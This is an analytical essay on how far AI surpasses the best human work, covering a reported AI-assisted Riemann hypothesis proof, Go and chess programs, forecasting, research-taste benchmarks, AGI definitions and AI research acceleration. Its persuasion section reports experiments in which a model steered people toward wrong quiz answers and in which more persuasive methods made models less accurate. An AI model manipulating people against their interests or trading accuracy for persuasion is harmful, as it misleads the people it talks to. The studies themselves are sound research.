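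There may already be a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has a draft of over 900 pages that he wrote without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready and has problems, and claimed proofs of this theorem nearly always fail. But if it holds up, one person could prove the theorem in a little over a decade, and the advantage Alpöge and Claude had over him was that they took only about six weeks.

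### New connections and new theories

Marcus wrote two days after the announcement that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts. It was too early to say that, because so few people could follow the proof. The obvious candidate for a new concept is the use of a long chain of theta lifts as a substitute for multiplicity. Theta lifts are old, but this use of them seems to be new. If it works on other problems, mathematicians will name it, teach it and regard it as the beginning of a theory; otherwise it will look like an ingenious combination. Tao thinks this process, in which mathematicians give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", is the slowest and most valuable stage of mathematics.

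The line between combining ideas and creating them was never very sharp for people either. Descartes joined algebra to geometry by giving points coordinates, and few would call that mere recombination. Tao told an interviewer in March, as Williams reports, that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. On that view, a surprising enough connection is as valuable as a new theory.

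Another, simpler reason AI has produced no famous theories is that hardly anybody has asked it for one. Solved problems make headlines, whereas it can take decades to find out whether a new definition is fruitful. Tao treats theory building as at least as important as problem solving and as needing its own analysis. The record of 2026 therefore provides no evidence that AI can build theories and only weak evidence that it can't.

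AI's mathematical ability has also remained very uneven so far, despite its success on famous problems. Before any of these results, the mathematician Daniel Litt suggested in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that this might happen. Three quarters of Thomas Bloom's 68 Erdős problems were still unsolved in late October, even after OpenAI's release, though a system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis might be expected to solve most of them.

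### When breadth raises the ceiling

Recombination may exceed the human ceiling in a way that breadth alone can't, even though a team of specialists has all the same knowledge. The team beat the AI in the imaginary exam with 40 fields, but each of those questions belonged to a single field. A proof that needs several fields at once also requires somebody to notice that they fit together.

Suppose mathematics has 60 fields and each mathematician knows three well. There are 1,770 pairs of fields, and about 600 suitably chosen people could cover them all. Any useful connection between two fields is therefore visible to somebody, even if that person is working on something else. The unit distance problem was probably like this.

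Suppose a proof needs five fields. There are about 5.5 million ways to choose five fields out of 60, and nobody who knows only three can cover any combination alone. A team of five specialists could, but somebody has to choose the team before knowing which fields matter. If 10,000 mathematicians formed 2,000 such teams, and each team spent a month on each combination, they would cover about 4% of the combinations in ten years and need about 230 years to try them all.

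Real mathematicians don't choose combinations at random, and good judgment would greatly reduce the time needed. They can also learn a fourth field if they suspect they need it. The calculation only shows how knowing more fields can make better work possible. An AI that knows all 60 fields may not know any of them better than its specialists do, but it can still notice connections that no person knows enough fields to notice and no team would find in the time allowed.

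The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate so far. Its ingredients come from all over number theory, and Maier found that nobody, Alpöge included, could explain it from end to end. A person might yet find a simpler proof, but I doubt any team could have assembled this one in six weeks, or even ten years, without AI.

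## How much room there is above the best human in other work

AI can do better work than any human only in tasks with *headroom*, which is the gap between the best human work and the best possible work. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so it has none. Mathematics has plenty, since it still has problems that no one has solved. For most other work, it is hard to say how much headroom there is.

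The best evidence of how much room is left above the best human is a proven limit on performance. Suppose a mathematician has proved that no delivery route through a set of towns can be shorter than 950 kilometres. If the best human planner has found a route of 960, no AI can shorten it by more than about 1%. In other tasks, chance sets the limit. Nobody can call more than half of fair coin tosses correctly in the long run, so a person who guesses is already doing as well as anything could. When the limit is unknown, researchers can compare the top performers. If the champion is far better than the runner-up, then at least the runner-up had room to improve. If the top performers are all about equally good, they may have reached the limit, or they may have learned the same habits and stopped improving at the same level.

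### Chess and Go

The best human chess players have ratings of about 2,840, and the strongest programs about 3,700. By the Elo formula, a program with a lead of 860 points should take about 99.3% of the points. The two ratings aren't strictly comparable, because programs earn theirs mostly against other programs. The gap is wider in the board game Go. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had a rating above 3,900, while DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A human rated 3,900 could expect to beat it in about one game in 1,600.

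These gaps are only a lower limit on the room above the best human, since nobody knows how well a perfect player would do. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. After his defeat, Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself, beat Master 89–11, as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts.

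A long plateau among dedicated experts is weak evidence that a task leaves no room for improvement. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any person, to estimate how much each move hurt the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years. It improved sharply after AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and strong programs became available the following year.

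### What people learned from the programs

Shin and colleagues found several signs that the professionals had learned something general from the programs rather than just memorising their moves. Players also improved on the roughly 60% of moves where they didn't choose what KataGo would have chosen, and on replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. They improved on moves 21 to 50 too, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Moves that took a game into a sequence nobody had played before also got better. They used to score 0.61 points below other moves on the study's quality index, and later scored only 0.09 below.

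A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but a natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) helps. Go players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. Bilalić and his co-authors also describe research in which the gains in Go levelled off within two years, at about two percentage points of move quality.

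Their own study of 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players found steady improvement over four decades and no significant effect yet from the newest programs, which use neural networks. Chess players had been training with programs stronger than themselves since the early 2000s, so perhaps they had less left to discover.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach superhuman chess directly. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself the game. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal calculations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, a test that eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The pattern also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than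 human ones.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. One went from 0 of 12 to 5, while another barely improved, from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had picked. The extra bishop move was worthwhile because the pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost.

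The study had only four players and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so part of what the grandmasters learned may have been to expect strange moves.

People can also learn a machine's strategy without anyone studying the machine's internal workings. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, paid 1,155 people to collect points by choosing ten moves through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept losses early on to reach links worth 400 points each. One of the 600 people in all-human groups discovered it. A learning program found it in under five minutes, by practising on 1,000 networks in the time people needed for six. The researchers put three such programs into the first generation of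 15 other groups, and each later generation could watch players from the one before. In nine of those groups, people were still using the strategy three generations after the last contact with a machine.

A strategy that people can copy after a few demonstrations isn't beyond human ability, even though 599 out of 600 people missed it. The program's advantage was speed, which gave it time to try things that people avoid. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery will spread among people if it is hard to find, easy to learn and visibly better than what they already do. AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes don't meet the condition of being easy to learn, since they haven't yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

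Superhuman quality is therefore partly teachable. A player can adopt an idea, such as provoking that pawn move, but knowing when the idea works may take more calculation than any person can do. That probably explains why professionals improved after 2016 and still lose every game to the programs.

### Forecasting and the limit set by chance

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real-world tasks leave as much room above the best human as chess does. They think trained people are already near the limit in forecasting political events and in persuading others to act against their own interests. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at either task.

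The usual measure of a forecast shows why headroom could be small. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, then:

*expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²*

Skill cannot reduce the first term. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% scores 0.22. Almost all of the second forecaster's score comes from the event's randomness, so even a perfect forecaster would do only 0.01 better.

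But *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. An election that is a coin toss to someone who has read the national polls may be a 70% bet to someone who has also read every local newspaper. An AI that can read all of them has a lower limit on its error than a person who can't, so the argument from chance doesn't show that no forecaster could do better than people do.

On ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025, and the best model had 0.101 (lower is better). From the trend, the institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Parity would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they expected AI to match trained people and then improve little further. A score that kept falling well below 0.081 on the same questions would be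 evidence against their prediction.

Computer experiments, unlike elections, can be rerun to see how much of the result was luck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine learning experiments, and reran 24 of the experiments nine times each to measure how much scores vary by chance. Predicting that each experiment would score the same as the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on the paper's scale, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the unavoidable error at about 0.21 or a little more. Models had closed about half of that gap. This left a lot of room above the best AI at this kind of forecasting, but the comparison didn't include human forecasters, so we can't tell how much of that room is above human performance.

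### Persuasion: better arguments or more facts

Nobody knows how far the most persuasive possible conversation could sway an average listener. Two experiments from 2025 give some idea of where AI is strong at persuasion.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues had people take an online quiz while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus. Quiz takers followed the model's suggestions about 7.6 percentage points more often than the human's. The model was also better at steering them to wrong answers, even though they earned money for right ones, which looks like persuading people to act against their own interests. However, the human persuaders were ordinary participants, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained persuaders.

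The larger experiment suggests that AI succeeds by making many factual claims. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al.) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, and models that made more factual claims generally changed more minds. Tailoring the message to the listener made little difference. Methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

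This suggests that the AI's advantage comes more from speed and breadth than from cleverer arguments. Given a day to prepare, a good campaigner could find most of the same facts about any one of the study's 707 political issues, but couldn't produce them within seconds for all 707. Whether that puts the AI above the human ceiling depends on the time allowed. Perhaps no person could match the model in a live ten-minute chat, but a professional might do just as well in a written leaflet. An experiment could separate the effect of speed and breadth from that of cleverer arguments by giving trained campaigners and a model the same list of facts and the same number of words.

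### Research with a measurable result

Research depends partly on *research taste*, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight machine learning tasks in which the best achievable score is far above what experts reach. The model being tested decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI wrote the code. Twenty-four experts worked under the same rules, at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

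Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It needed about 2.3 times less computing than the best expert to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The figure of 2.3 measures how efficiently the model used computing. Jaffe and Sherburn measure the quality of its final work separately. Since December 2025, the computing advantage has doubled about every three months, while final quality relative to the expert has doubled only about every 15 months.

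None of the 540 final model submissions that were checked for new ideas had a component that wasn't already in the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. They all combined or adjusted known methods, so the tasks probably leave room for better results than people or AI have achieved.

### Work that people have to grade

Most professional work has no score that would show whether AI is better than the best human. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to grade 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2's criticisms were less often correct (86.2% against 92.3%), but the correct ones were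 more often significant.

The percentages make the AI reviewers look better than they are, because each could make at most five criticisms, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. A reviewer who has to leave out weaker points will have a higher success rate. The top-rated humans' criticisms earned full marks 544 times and GPT-5.2's 259 times, so an author would have got about twice as many useful points from the human. Three AI reviewers wouldn't make up the difference as easily as three people would, because AI reviewers made the same criticisms as each other about six times as often as human reviewers did.

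No human reviewer had made about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms. The scientists found these correct about as often as the others but rated them highly significant less often. They may have been minor points, or specialists may underrate problems that their field doesn't usually worry about. The significance ratings also weren't very consistent, since two scientists grading the same criticism on a three-level scale agreed 60% of the time.

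AI does less well in economics. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 papers written entirely by AI with 41 recent papers from two leading journals. Only seven of the AI papers, or 0.8%, beat the median human paper on both idea and execution. Perhaps only a quarter of the human papers would meet that standard, because the two scores were almost unrelated. The standard was also high because editors had already selected the human papers from a much larger number of submissions. Even so, the AI papers were far behind, especially on ideas. Nearly three quarters of them used the same basic design, which compares changes in places that adopted a policy with changes in places that didn't.

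Only language models graded these papers. Models trained on past publication decisions scored the ideas, and another model scored the execution. A model trained on those decisions learns what journals have tended to accept, so it could easily give a low score to an idea better than anything they have published, if the idea looked different enough.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) used both human and AI graders. Nineteen models proposed studies of American politics, and doctoral students compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which were which. Graders usually preferred the newest models' designs to Snyder's, although his published designs had to work with real data and the proposals only had to sound as if they would. Graders mostly thought Snyder's questions would teach us more.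 But the human graders did not consistently agree with each other about the quality of questions, so even a model with much better questions might not have won.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found that experts reviewing AI research proposals, without knowing who wrote them, gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. It concludes that these were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. That is the likelier explanation, since most unusual ideas are bad, but experts would probably also give low ratings to an idea that was too far ahead of them. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised Lee and the commentators, and a panel judging the move alone might well have rated it poorly. AlphaGo's play could be tested by whether it won the game, but a research proposal has no comparable test until somebody carries it out.

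The same difficulty affects *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), which tests whether AI can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart, and it counts the proposal they preferred as the right answer. Other researchers chose that proposal an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. Guessing would get 50%. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

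Suppose each researcher picks the truly better proposal 87% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance that they agree is:

*0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77*

That matches the human figure. A perfect judge would disagree with the answer key whenever the key was wrong, and so score only 87%. It could therefore beat people by only about ten points, which is also about the margin of error with 92 pairs. If researchers share some of their mistakes, because they trained together or follow the same fashions, a perfect judge could even score below 77% and look worse than the researchers.

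This is very unlikely to be what happened to the current models. The researchers were confident that the proposals in each pair differed greatly, so even a better judge should agree with them about most pairs. Scores near 50% suggest that the models are bad at this task. But if a later model scored 75%, TASTE couldn't show whether it was slightly worse than the researchers or much better. To find out, somebody would have to carry out both proposals in many of the pairs where the model and the researchers disagree, and see which led to something useful.

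## Which advantage a forecast is about

Most arguments about an AI forecast are about its date, but its definition of the predicted AI shows which advantage it concerns. A reader can check the definition's comparisons with people to see whether AI that did expert-level work cheaply, but never did better work, would meet it. If so, the forecast can come true without any AI doing better work than humans can.

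### From superhuman coders to Einstein

AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a milestone called the superhuman coder. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it as AI that can do the best human coder's job in AI research, "but faster, and cheaply enough to run lots of copies". In the full definition, an AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. The copies must also cover the specialities of the other top coders.

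This definition requires advantages in speed, cost and breadth, but the superhuman coder's best program can be exactly as good as the best human coder's. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* leaves research taste, or having good ideas about what to program, out of the definition, although two of the forecasters expected the first such system to have at least as much of it as a median researcher at a leading company.

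The next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, does for all of AI research what the coder does for programming, so it too only has to match the best human's work. The superintelligent AI researcher is the first milestone that requires better work than any human's. Kokotajlo and Lifland require it to be twice as far above the top researcher at an AI company as that researcher is above the median one, counting in doublings. If the top researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, which is two doublings, the AI's work would have to be worth 16 times the top researcher's, which is four doublings.

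Their last milestone, artificial superintelligence, requires a similar lead over the best human at every cognitive task. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes an AI that would be a better physicist than Einstein and a better company founder than Elon Musk, and could think far faster than either.

Forecasters sometimes keep a name and change what it means. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), a superhuman AI researcher only has to match a company's best researchers, and no longer has to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. The group's dates from before and after that change are therefore forecasts of different systems. The new model also replaces the superhuman coder with an automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple test for an automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all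 its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An AI could pass that test by writing cheap and competent code.

The AI Impacts surveys ask thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". "More cheaply" is a cost advantage and "every task" is breadth. "Better" means better than human workers, most of whom aren't the best in the world at their jobs. Machines that did every task slightly better than the typical employee, and at a lower cost, would meet the definition. A respondent who took "human workers" to mean the best ones would be answering a much harder question.

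The answers also depend heavily on other parts of the wording. The AI Futures Project notes that the median date in the 2023 survey was 2047 when the question was about all tasks and 2116 when it was about all occupations. Both versions compare machines with workers in the same way, so the 69-year gap isn't due to which advantage people had in mind.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks systems only by the quality of their work. An "Expert" system performs at least as well as 90% of skilled adults, and a "Virtuoso" at least as well as 99%. A "Superhuman" system performs better than any individual, though it could still do worse than a good team. AI that did ordinary expert work would stay at "Expert" however cheap it became.

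Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combined all the advantages in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Merely expert-level work wouldn't meet that standard, but work as good as a typical laureate's would come close, and many laureates are well below the best person in their field. Amodei expects much of the benefit to come from having so many fast copies, and warns that slow experiments and scarce data would hold them back.

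In late 2026, two founders of Google DeepMind gave similar dates for AGI but set very different standards for it. Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses the term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, so cheap expert-level work would exceed that standard. Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He proposes testing whether AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

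Ordinary physicists of 1911 didn't find general relativity, so expert-level work probably wouldn't pass this test. But Einstein did, so a system that passed would have matched the best human work without exceeding it. The result would also depend on how many attempts the system could make. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and a program could check thousands of mediocre theories against that drift. The testers would have to limit the attempts and avoid steering the system towards the answer they already know.

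| Definition | Faster or cheaper than people? | How broad? | Better than the best human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Not required | Most things a typical person can do | No |
| AI Impacts surveys | Cheaper | Every task | No, only better than workers |
| Automated coder | Cheap enough to replace the staff | All coding at an AI company | No |
| Superhuman coder | Both, with 30 times the speed | All coding for AI research | No |
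| Superhuman AI researcher, 2025 version | Both, with 30 times the speed | All AI research | No, equal to the best |
| Relativity test (Hassabis) | Not required | One discovery | No, equal to Einstein |
| Country of geniuses (Amodei) | 10 to 100 times faster, in millions of copies | Most relevant fields | Unclear: better than a laureate |
| "Superhuman" in *Levels of AGI* | Not required | A wide range of tasks | Yes, compared with individuals |
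| Superintelligent AI researcher | Both | All AI research | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Artificial superintelligence (AI 2027) | Both | Every cognitive task | Yes, by a wide margin |

Three of these have "superhuman" in their names, but only the one from *Levels of AGI* requires AI to do anything better than the best human.

### What a fast coder does for research

AI 2027 has its milestones in that order because its forecasters expect each system to help build the next. How quickly this happens depends on how much faster research goes when only part of it speeds up. If a share *s* of the work can't go any faster, and the rest goes *S* times faster, then:

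*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ S)*

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 80 for writing code and 20 for waiting while experiments run. If AI writes the code 100 times faster, the coding takes 0.8 days, but the whole project still takes 20.8. With *s* = 0.2 and *S* = 100, the speed-up is about 4.8. Making the AI another ten times faster raises that only to 4.98, and faster coding can never raise it above 5.

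Kokotajlo and Lifland reached nearly the same number by adding up separate guesses about how much faster coding would help a research team. They assumed superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster and make AI software improve about five times faster. For the later milestones, they assumed speed-ups of 25, 250 and 2,000 times. According to the formula, a 25-fold speed-up is possible only if at most 4% of the original work stays as slow as before, and a 2,000-fold speed-up only if at most 0.05% does. AI research depends on experiments that take time on a limited number of chips, so faster thinking alone could hardly produce such speed-ups.

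Research taste can, because a researcher who chooses experiments better needs fewer of them. If better taste reduces the number of experiments by a factor of *q*, the formula becomes:

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s ÷ q + (1 − s) ÷ S)*

The AI Futures Project assumes in its later model that a one-in-a-thousand researcher gets about 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as a median one. With *q* = 3.7, the speed-up in the example rises from 4.8 to about 16.

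None of that gain requires better taste than the best human researchers have. An AI company has few such researchers, but cheap copies of an AI that merely equalled them could choose every experiment. Further gains would require better taste than any person has, and the model estimates them by extrapolation. If taste keeps growing by the same factor with each standard deviation, a superintelligent AI researcher would get about 14 times as much from each experiment as a one-in-a-thousand human. Nobody has observed a researcher that good. The project's model includes an upper limit on taste, but the real limit is unknown.

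### Trading copies for speed or taste

In the AI Futures Project's model, 100 times as many coders get about as much done as the original number working ten times as fast, because people or programs working in parallel have to divide up the work and wait for each other. The model then combines coding with computing power for experiments, neither of which can fully replace the other, and multiplies the result by research taste. A company with plenty of computing power therefore gains a lot from more coders at first, but later gains mostly from better taste.

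How much later is very uncertain. The model's 90% range for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times. In the simpler formula, that would mean the share of work nobody can speed up is anywhere from 50% down to 0.5%.

Tom Davidson and Houlden, at the research organisation Forethought, model the same process differently. They start from how quickly the computing needed for a fixed level of AI performance has fallen, and convert improvements in the AI into an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures Project considers parallel researchers a much less natural unit than research taste. The conversion works if some number of ordinary researchers could do what a better one does. If each attempt by an ordinary researcher has almost no chance of success, that number could be too large to be meaningful.

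The choice of advantage matters most for whether AI research would keep accelerating after AI took it over. Each doubling of research speed helps the next one come sooner, but new ideas also get harder to find. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the later model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes ten months, ten doublings would take less than three years at the first ratio and almost 22 years at the second. The AI Futures Project isn't confident in either ratio, and 38% of its simulations still had doublings that got shorter.

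Critics of AI 2027 object that the supply of chips would hold back even AIs that were excellent researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* agrees that chip supply matters, but replies that researchers who think faster must get something more out of the same chips. It also cites a survey that asked human AI researchers to imagine having many AI helpers but no extra computing power. Most said their research would go somewhat faster. Even small gains could compound, but none of these researchers had ever worked that way, so the survey doesn't establish how large the gains would be.

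People can also be the bottleneck. *The Wire* (AI Forecast Ledger, October 2026) summarised a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review it all. In the formula, reviewing is part of the share *s*, which in this case grows as the agents write more.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have seen

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The tasks came from researchers and would each take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

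If the agents' successes took no time and people did everything else at their old pace, work consisting only of checks would go 4.8 times as fast, and work consisting only of inference code 1.3 times as fast. At the agents' average success rate of 46%, the speed-up would be 1.9. These figures leave out the time people spend finding out which attempts failed. They also leave out the extra experiments that a researcher with cheap agents can run, which nobody would otherwise have had time for.

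So OpenAI's agents were still well short of an automated coder, unless the company's strongest internal systems were much better than the ones its researchers used every day. They weren't especially cheap, either. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. The 46% is a pass rate, so it doesn't show whether the agents did better work than a researcher would have.

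METR looked at the pace of progress instead. With access to internal evidence at Anthropic, it estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR also found no bottleneck so far that would prevent further acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

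In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimates that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, although the simple trends and models they tried gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will at least match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. AI could reach either milestone without producing better work than the best humans can.

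Another estimate of 1.7 is easy to confuse with this one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mentions a private estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI had made the labour in AI research 1.7 times as productive. That is a much smaller effect, because research also needs computing power. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, labour 1.7 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.26 times as fast. The labour would have to be 5.7 times as fast to make the whole project 1.7 times as fast.

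The group's dates have moved in both directions, and not always because of news about AI. In December 2025 its model's median date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, mostly because the forecasters corrected how they modelled the early effects of automation. Part of the old estimate came from a bug. By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after coding agents improved faster than expected. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that to 75%. That is a good record for a scenario that many people thought absurd, but most of the evidence concerns benchmarks, revenue and coding. It doesn't test the part of the scenario in which AI becomes far better than any human researcher.

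### The Riemann forecasts

Forecasters had a rare chance to predict something no human had done with the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in December 2059. By July 2026 their forecast had moved to the 2040s, and a week before the announcement on 20 November it was near 2035, according to Mowshowitz. Users don't always return to revise their predictions, so some of these were out of date, and an up-to-date forecast would probably have been somewhat earlier than 2035.

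Other forecasters did no better. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers. Their median forecast was about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. Mowshowitz reports that when somebody asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

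Three months before the proof, the news gave little reason to expect it. Scientific American wrote in August that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) treated Claude's failure to prove it that month as what anyone familiar with the problem would have expected.

Some forecasts depended on who would get the credit. A June 2026 forecast on Metaculus also had a median of December 2035, but its question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*, requires AI to solve a Millennium problem without human help and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Levent Alpöge guided Claude towards the Riemann proof, so that proof wouldn't count even after publication. In February 2026, Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by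 2028?* reproduced a small play-money market that gave a 20% chance to people and AI working together, 3% to AI alone, 1.7% to people alone and 75% to no proof.

#### How bad was the miss?

A median of 2035 still leaves some chance of a proof in 2026. If forecasters thought a proof equally likely in every year, a median nine years away implies about a 7% chance within the next year, and events with a 7% chance do happen. The forecast from November 2025 is harder to defend, because its median was 34 years away, which implies about a 2% chance within a year under the same assumption. Someone who had said 20% would have given ten times as much probability to what happened, which is a good but not decisive reason to trust that person's method more.

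Similar forecasts missed in the same direction, which is stronger evidence. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. People who followed the subject closely underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics in general, not just on the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named this problem for decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so it wasn't picked afterwards as an embarrassing example.

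But the forecasters hadn't necessarily underestimated how good AI's ideas would become. To predict a date for the proof, they had to guess how capable AI would be, how hard the easiest proof was, and whether a strong mathematician would spend months directing AI towards it. A forecaster might have correctly predicted that AI wouldn't be able to build an extensive new theory by 2026, but wrongly assumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis required one. If the proof mostly combined known ideas from many parts of number theory, forecasters underestimated what AI could do with its breadth of knowledge.

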